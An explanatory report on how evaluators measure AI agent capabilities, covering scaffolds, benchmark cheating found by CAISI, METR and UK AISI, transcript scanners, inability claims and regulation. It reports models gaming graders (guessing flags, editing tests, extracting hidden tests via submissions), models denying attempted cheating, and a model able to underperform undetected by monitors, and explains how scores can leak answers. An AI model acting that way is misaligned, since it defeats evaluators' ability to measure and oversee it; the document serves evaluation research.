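Models also give up on tasks they could probably finish. METR (2025) released MALT, a collection of 10,919 labelled transcripts that includes 32 cases of models giving up unprompted with ample resources left. In one, the agent stopped after using half its tokens on a task that people and other models had completed. METR warns that the collection doesn't show how often this happens, because its staff searched for unusual runs.

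These faults don't always change a result much. According to a comment on a forum post by tdko, GPT-5's time horizon without spurious failures would have been 161 minutes instead of 137. That increase of about 18% is well within the usual uncertainty of METR's estimates.

### Cheating in CAISI's evaluations

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as solving a task in a way that exploits a gap between what it is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. They divide it into solution contamination, where the model gets hold of the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring code without doing the intended work. CAISI searched its old transcripts for both and found these successful cases:

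| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of runs | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking challenges) | Finding flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% | GPT-5 (3 cases), o3 (1) |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Looking up a newer version of the code | 0.1% | o3 (2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing the tests without a real fix | 0.2% | o4-mini (5) |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (15 tasks) | Causing the required effect without using the intended security flaw | 4.8% | Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o |

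The percentages are lower bounds and averages over all the models, so they understate the effect on the models that cheated. On SWE-bench Verified, five cases of this kind of cheating added a percentage point to o4-mini's score, while the other four models gained nothing from it. CVE-Bench has so few tasks that a loophole in one of them can change a model's score by almost seven points, and several models found the same loopholes.

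Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. In one analysis, CAISI found that all 14 models tried to guess a flag on Cybench without solving the challenge, some on most of their attempts, but none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, five models edited the tests, which didn't raise their scores because the benchmark restores the original tests before grading.

Newer models still try to cheat, as all five did in UK AISI's July 2026 analysis of hacking tasks. The Decoder reports that the rates, over 475 runs per model, ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. UK AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. The institute reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated any of them.

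Models can also differ sharply in how often they exploit the same shortcuts. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks with built-in shortcuts and found that the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If a benchmark has a loophole, running every model in the same scaffold doesn't make the comparison fair, because part of the gap between two scores may reflect how often each model exploits the loophole.

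### Standard rules for each benchmark

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that benchmark developers specify what an agent may use and which rules its prompt should contain. CAISI saw the need for this after running SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install software. It discovered only by reading other evaluators' transcripts that they ran the benchmark offline, which made the scores less comparable than they looked.

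CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline. In hacking evaluations, it lets models install software and visit approved websites, because human hackers also consult documentation and blocking all internet access could make a model look weaker than it would be in practice.

CAISI also rewrote its prompts. The old CVE-Bench instructions told models not to look up further details of the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the target's source code. The instructions also didn't require models to use the specified vulnerability. The new version permits the download and warns that achieving the required effect any other way will count as a failure. Clear rules make scores easier to interpret, because a model that takes a shortcut that the prompt doesn't mention may have misread the task. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms when CAISI searched transcripts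 for cheating.

An evaluator has to enforce the rules, or models that ignore them will gain an advantage over models that follow them. CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs if cheating is rare, and building a check into the scoring if it is common. When a model cheats often, either choice can change its score substantially.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested on its ReAct agent. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

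METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the runs with cheating. The last column below gives an invented example in which a model makes 20 attempts at ten-hour tasks, with six honest successes, six honest failures and eight runs with cheating. The example assumes, as before, that the odds of success halve when task length doubles.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval | Invented example |
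|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 10 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | 23 hours |

None of these rules measures how the model would have done without cheating. Counting the runs as failures assumes it would have failed every time, while discarding them assumes it would have done as well as on its other runs. The second assumption is probably too generous if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck. In the example, the figure without cheating would then be between 4.3 and 10 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

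METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It distrusts its tasks beyond 16 hours, and the two larger figures are far above that. Under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting the cheating as success would put it far ahead of both.

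METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

Other models' results on long tasks also need the kind of correction applied to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Cheating therefore matters more for the newest models, whose time horizons depend most on the longest tasks.

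### When a useful feature becomes a loophole

Letting an agent submit several answers helps it recover from mistakes and is fairly safe when the answer is a long flag. It is riskier on a programming task, where the scorer may run the submitted code against hidden tests and the code may be able to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests.

Scores can reveal answers even if the code can't reach the tests. Suppose a task has 20 hidden yes-or-no questions and the scorer reports how many answers are right. A model could submit 20 guesses, change one at a time, and see whether the score went up or down. After at most 21 submissions, it would know every answer without solving any of the questions.

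Unlimited submissions affected different models in different ways. B4 used them to repeat its refusals, many models use them to fix errors, and GPT-5.6 Sol used them to look for the tests. The submit tool worked as designed each time. A reference agent can need changing when a new model arrives, even if it has no bug and suited every earlier model.

Prompts can cause similar trouble. METR believes the wording of the scaffold's prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Telling an agent never to give up might help a model that tends to quit early but push another towards shortcuts.

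An evaluator can limit the number of submissions, report only whether an answer passed, or run the submitted code where it can't reach the tests. The first two changes also remove useful feedback for models that aren't exploiting the tests, so new scores may be lower than old ones for reasons unrelated to ability.

Another option is to hold back a second set of tests for the final score, as CAISI suggests for catching solutions that hard-code the expected answers. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating in programming, found that held-out tests worked best at detecting outright hacks on clearly specified problems and were less reliable at detecting solutions built on rules of thumb.

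### Trial runs, published scores and transcript scanners

A small trial will catch common faults. If a fault affects 30% of runs, an evaluator who reads ten transcripts has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. If it affects 1% of runs, the chance is about 10%, and the evaluator would have to read about 300 transcripts to have a 95% chance. For cheating as rare as CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified, a 95% chance would require reading well over 1,000 transcripts.

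Evaluators can improve their chances of spotting a fault in the setup by choosing which transcripts to read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide with contributors from UK AISI, CAISI and METR, suggests looking at runs that hit a limit, runs that succeeded unusually fast, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

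Evaluators can also check their setup by trying to reproduce a published score, as CAISI did when it tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers. A score much lower than the developer's suggests a fault in the setup. A matching score is less informative, because both setups may share the same fault. For example, some SWE-bench Verified tasks contained a record of later changes to the code, including the fix. Two evaluators who left that record in place could get similar scores that were both wrong. Evaluators also can't use this check for an unreleased model or a private set of tasks.

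To find rare faults, evaluators use scanners, programs that search every transcript for a particular sign. Simple text matching works for a standard error message but not for refusals, which models word in many ways. Dubois and colleagues tried searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", and missed some clear refusals. They then had a language model sort transcripts into four categories. In early tests on a few transcripts, the model sometimes started doing the hacking task instead of classifying the transcript, so they changed its prompt.

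CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a scanner that gives each transcript to three language models, along with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts a detection if the average is at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. This removes false alarms, but it can't reveal cheating that the scanner missed.

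The known error rates depend heavily on what the scanner is looking for:

| Scanner | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals (Dubois and colleagues) | 400 transcripts labelled by a researcher | 99.0% in the right one of four categories |
| Cheating and deliberate underperformance (METR's MALT) | Transcripts that people had reviewed | The best scanners caught 80–90% of cases, with false alarms on 5% of the other runs |
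| Cheating on machine learning tasks (*BAITBENCH*, 2026) | 25 cases with clear labels, mostly chosen because they were hard | Each of two language models agreed with people on 19 |

The *BAITBENCH* result also shows that agreement between scanners doesn't guarantee they are right. Its two language models agreed on 93.6% of all runs, but among the hard cases that people had labelled, their shared verdict was wrong on 5 of 23.

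Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and a scanner flags 85% of them and 5% of the rest. It will flag about 58 runs, but only 8 or 9 of those will involve cheating. The scanner is still useful, because a person can read 58 transcripts much faster than 1,000, but an evaluator who automatically failed every flagged run would mostly fail honest runs. If 120 of the 1,000 runs involved cheating, about 70% of the flagged runs would be ones that cheated.

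The one or two cases that the scanner misses hardly affect an average over 1,000 runs. They matter much more if they fall on the few longest tasks, or if the evaluator wants to know whether a model can do something even once. Every success on such tasks is therefore worth reading, whether or not the scanner flagged it.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In UK AISI's experiments, models didn't reliably admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. METR found that access to a model's reasoning made little difference to how well scanners detected cheating, probably because cheating usually leaves traces in the code or commands. Access to the reasoning helped much more with detecting deliberate underperformance, which may leave no other trace.

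These error rates may not hold for the next model. METR cautions that MALT has few natural examples and that many of the prompted ones are obvious, so a scanner could do well on them and still miss subtler behaviour. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to revalidate a scanner whenever they change the language model that runs it.

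## Can a low score with a standard agent show that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

A low score with a standard agent can't show on its own that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because the same model might do better with another scaffold. The score supports that conclusion only if there is also good reason to believe that no scaffold available to the relevant users would bring the model past the danger threshold.

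### From a lower bound to an inability claim

Let P(m, s) be the true success rate of model *m* with scaffold *s* on some set of dangerous tasks, where *s* also covers the prompts, tools and token budget. Let S be all the scaffolds that a particular user could obtain or build. The most that this user could get from the model is then

C(m) = the highest P(m, s) for any *s* in S.

If the reference agent's scaffold *r* is in S, C(m) is at least P(m, r). Testing more scaffolds can raise this lower bound but never reduce it.

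An inability claim requires an upper bound on C(m) that is below the danger threshold T. A low reference score establishes this only if every other scaffold in S would also leave the model below T. Nobody has run most of those scaffolds, so the evidence for this condition has to be indirect.

Successes are easier to interpret than failures. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a system that completes a task conclusively shows that it has the capability. That claim is slightly too strong for agents, because they sometimes cheat. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that exploited flaws in the tasks or scoring.

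### A worked example

Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that could solve at least 50% of a certain kind of hacking task. An evaluator runs the reference agent on 100 of these tasks, and it solves 30. After tuning on separate tasks, the agent solves 38 of the 100. To allow for untried scaffolds, the evaluator then assumes that the best of them would multiply the odds of success by 1.5, which is close to the gain Claude Opus 4.5 showed on SWE-bench Pro when it moved from a standard scaffold to Claude Code.

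| | Estimate | Top of the 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reference agent | 30% | 39% |
| Tuned agent | 38% | 48% |
| Tuned agent, with the allowance for untested scaffolds | 48% | 58% |

The model passes if the evaluator makes no allowance for untested scaffolds, because even the top of the tuned agent's interval is below the 50% threshold. Once the allowance is included, the evaluator can no longer rule out that the model reaches the threshold. The evaluator can claim inability only if untested scaffolds would raise the odds of success by no more than about 10%. Running 1,000 tasks instead of 100 would raise that limit to about 44%, and unlimited tasks would raise it to 63%.

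An allowance of 50% is far too small for an untuned agent, because tuning alone raised the odds by 43%. An evaluator who had skipped the tuning and applied the same allowance to the reference score would have got an upper figure of 49% and passed the model.

In 2024 METR published an example protocol for testing whether models could cause harm autonomously. If a safety argument needs 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold and the confidence interval includes that threshold, the protocol requires the evaluator either to run more attempts, with a correction for stopping early, or to treat the model as above the threshold. Even if an agent fails all of ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could be as high as 26% (the 95% upper limit). After 100 failures in 100 attempts, it could still be as high as 3%.

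The threshold also has to fit the threat. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If attempts are cheap and failures go unnoticed, a 10% success rate may be enough for an attacker. OpenAI therefore recommends considering the expected cost per success as well as the success rate.

### Whose scaffolds count?

The answer depends on which users the evaluator is worried about. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, aims to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could extract from a model. OpenAI tests at the most capable settings, with the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, the policy also suggests fine-tuning the model, since outsiders could do the same.

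OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons is about helping novices who have basic technical training. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" threshold is to enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. A model could therefore have a dangerous capability when an expert uses it but not when a novice does.

An attacker's skill doesn't reliably predict which scaffold they will use, though, because a novice can download one built by an expert. Scaffolds are also getting easier to build. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its red team used Codex to build a custom scaffold that inserted a reusable method of bypassing the safeguards and kept it in place across many turns. The test was of safeguards rather than hacking ability, but someone who wants a better hacking agent can get the same kind of help.

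Computing power is harder to share, and the AI Security Institute notes that some elicitation methods, such as having several copies of a model work together, need more of it.

### Evidence that other scaffolds wouldn't help

An evaluator can try several scaffolds. If nine have failed to reach the threshold and an attacker picks a tenth at random from the same pool, the tenth has a one in ten chance of being the best of the ten, and even the best might not reach the threshold. But a serious attacker would build a scaffold for the target instead of picking one at random. The nine may also share a weakness. Nine variants of ReAct without compaction could all fail on a task that needs a long run, so three scaffolds with very different designs may be better evidence.

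A low score is also stronger evidence of inability if it stops rising as the evaluator spends more tokens or more time on tuning. In a UK AISI test on simulated networks, scores rose by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens and were still rising at that point, so they couldn't support a claim of inability. Even when scores level off, the result applies only to the scaffold tested. On OpenAI's own simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better with compaction. Without compaction, scores may level off only because the context window is full.

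OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run its models in Codex at least once, as a "common floor". This should catch cases in which a reference agent suits a model badly. A Codex run is weaker evidence of the most a model can do, because Codex is a programming product that wasn't designed to get the best performance from a model in a cyberattack. METR found that Codex and Claude Code had no clear advantage over its own scaffolds, but that finding also comes from software tasks, and from only two models.

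Repeated testing after release can catch later improvements in scaffolding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that better scaffolding may require new safeguards even if the model hasn't changed. Retesting works reasonably well for a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model, though someone may use the new scaffold before the retest. If the weights are public, the developer can't take them back, so a retest may only reveal that the original claim was wrong.

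New tools and other models are a problem for every kind of evidence above. An attacker could ask a strong model for innocent-looking pieces of a plan and give the rest to an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Tests of either model alone might miss what the pair can do. OpenAI tests some combinations. For example, it gave GPT-6 Astra access to specialised biology models for a task on how viruses evolve. But an evaluator can't test a model with one that comes out next year.

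Combining models also makes it harder to tell which one has the capability. Suppose two models together succeed 60% of the time. If one of them succeeds 55% of the time alone, the other adds little, but if it succeeds only 5% of the time alone, the other adds a lot. An evaluator testing a combination should therefore also test it without the model being evaluated.

All of this assumes that the model is trying to do well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. This result came mostly from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so it isn't evidence that Astra does so on its own. But if a model did hold back whenever it suspected a test, its scores could be misleading no matter how many scaffolds evaluators tried. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance by suggesting that high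 scores might lead to restrictions on the model. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, although in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test.

### How large should a safety margin be?

METR's 2024 protocol included an early version of the allowance in the worked example. The evaluator would measure a score, adjust it for the improvement that further elicitation or training might bring, and compare the adjusted score with the threshold. The adjustment depended on the decision being made. For example, a decision to release a model's weights would call for an allowance for fine-tuning by others.

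METR also wanted evaluators to declare that their margin was sufficient. Someone could later compare the projected capabilities with what agents achieved. Such comparisons would be very useful, because the size of the margin is otherwise mostly a guess based on past scaffolds. A guess based on the chat models of early 2024 would not have helped much with o1-preview, which needed a different kind of agent.

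METR didn't think it could defend a full set of thresholds, but it offered one "very conservative" bound. If a model's time horizon was under an hour, METR thought that keeping, using or releasing it, or training a version with up to four times the compute, was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. METR calculated time horizons differently then, so the figures aren't directly comparable with today's. Still, its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, so evaluators can no longer use this bound to argue that a leading model's risk is that low.

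A wide margin can also make evaluators too cautious. To allow for a threefold increase in the odds when the danger threshold is 50%, an evaluator would have to treat every model that scores above 25% as dangerous, before allowing for sampling error. This isn't a problem for a model that scores 2%, but it could lead to expensive, unnecessary safeguards for one that scores 30%.

### What the rules require

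In the European Union, the main text is the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The elicitation must also match the capabilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Examples of elicitation include fine-tuning and changes to scaffolding, tools, prompts and computing power.

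A developer would struggle to meet that standard with one run of an untuned reference agent. But the Code's standard is for effort, so a developer could meet it and still underestimate a model. METR's (2025) template for company policies, based partly on the Code, also includes "appropriate safety margins" but leaves their size to judgement.

The Code is optional, and developers can show compliance in other ways. The underlying rules took effect for new models in August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026.

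California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. It is unclear what counts as a violation, so a company that promises to use the best available scaffolds might take on more legal risk than one that promises only "appropriate" testing. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against standards from other high-risk industries, and the median score was 18%, partly because so many commitments were vague.

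### OpenAI's lower bound

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, and commits OpenAI to take this uncertainty into account. A post on the AI Lab Watch blog, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the whole point of the tests is to find an upper bound.

The criticism has some force, because OpenAI does draw conclusions of inability from low scores. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company repeats that its evaluations give a lower bound. It then concludes that the models don't need to be treated as Critical in biology, because none of three tests passed its threshold. It reached the same conclusion about Astra from four tests:

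| Test | Threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which altered virus shells will package DNA | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting mutations in an evolving virus (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Three of these scores are far from the threshold, which provides some margin. The virus-shell score is closer. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra scored 0.528, 0.529 and 0.528 on that test, which could mean that the models have stopped improving at the task or that the setup limits them all. In July, OpenAI described the test computer as having a GPU, but in September it described the computer as running on a CPU. If that was a real change and not a correction, Astra had less computing power than a well-equipped user would. In its explanation of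 the biology result, OpenAI doesn't quantify how much a better setup might add.

A test that OpenAI was retiring shows how little a low score can mean. The model had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target, but OpenAI didn't tell it there was only one. Astra scored 0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If naming the right protein was enough to pass, picking one at random would have scored 20%, so weak biochemistry alone probably doesn't explain Astra's score.

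OpenAI calculates an upper bound for one source of error, refusals. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. This adjustment is possible because refusals are visible and the most they could add to the score is known. There is no equivalent adjustment for a weak scaffold, because nobody can count the answers that a better one would have produced. For the same reason, OpenAI's description of tests at maximum reasoning effort as giving "an upper bound of capabilities" can be true only of the reasoning settings.

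In July 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, after the models failed to carry out full attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. In August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a newer model. By Astra's release in September, OpenAI had concluded that it met the threshold. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard because it doesn't treat a lack of evidence as proof of inability. OpenAI may change this policy, since it was rewriting its safety framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

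### The case against testing the strongest possible agent

An inability claim has to limit the set S of scaffolds it covers, because a scaffold can do the task without relying on the model's abilities. For example, a scaffold that launched a prewritten cyberattack whenever the model replied would succeed even with GPT-2. A claim that covered every conceivable scaffold would therefore be false for every model.

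OpenAI considers it impractical to build a custom scaffold for every model and task, and warns that safeguard tests with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. If the realistic attacker is a small criminal group with $1,000, a success that took specialists a month and $1 million is weak evidence about that threat. False alarms also do harm. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 get in the way of some harmless users, and people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. METR had similar concerns in 2024, when it tried to design a protocol that wasn't overly conservative and that a small team could complete in about a month for a few million dollars.

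These are good reasons to limit the claim to particular users and a particular period. An evaluator might claim, for example, that nobody with public scaffolds, $10,000 and a month could get the model above 50% on a set of tasks before the end of next year. The evaluator can partly test this by giving a skilled team the same resources and seeing what score it reaches. If the team reaches 35%, the claim looks fairly good, although another team might do better and next year's tools will be different.

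However, a developer could choose which attacker to assume based on the verdict it wants. Fixing the attacker's assumed resources before testing and letting outsiders challenge those assumptions would help. METR warned of a related danger, that a developer whose model crosses a threshold will be under pressure to design new tests that produce the result it wants.

Developers can also avoid having to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability by treating it as dangerous and relying on safeguards, as OpenAI does with Astra in biology. This is much harder with an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards. Its developer may have little to rely on except the claim that the model lacks the capability, and that claim has to hold for years while anyone can download the model, fine-tune it and build new scaffolds.
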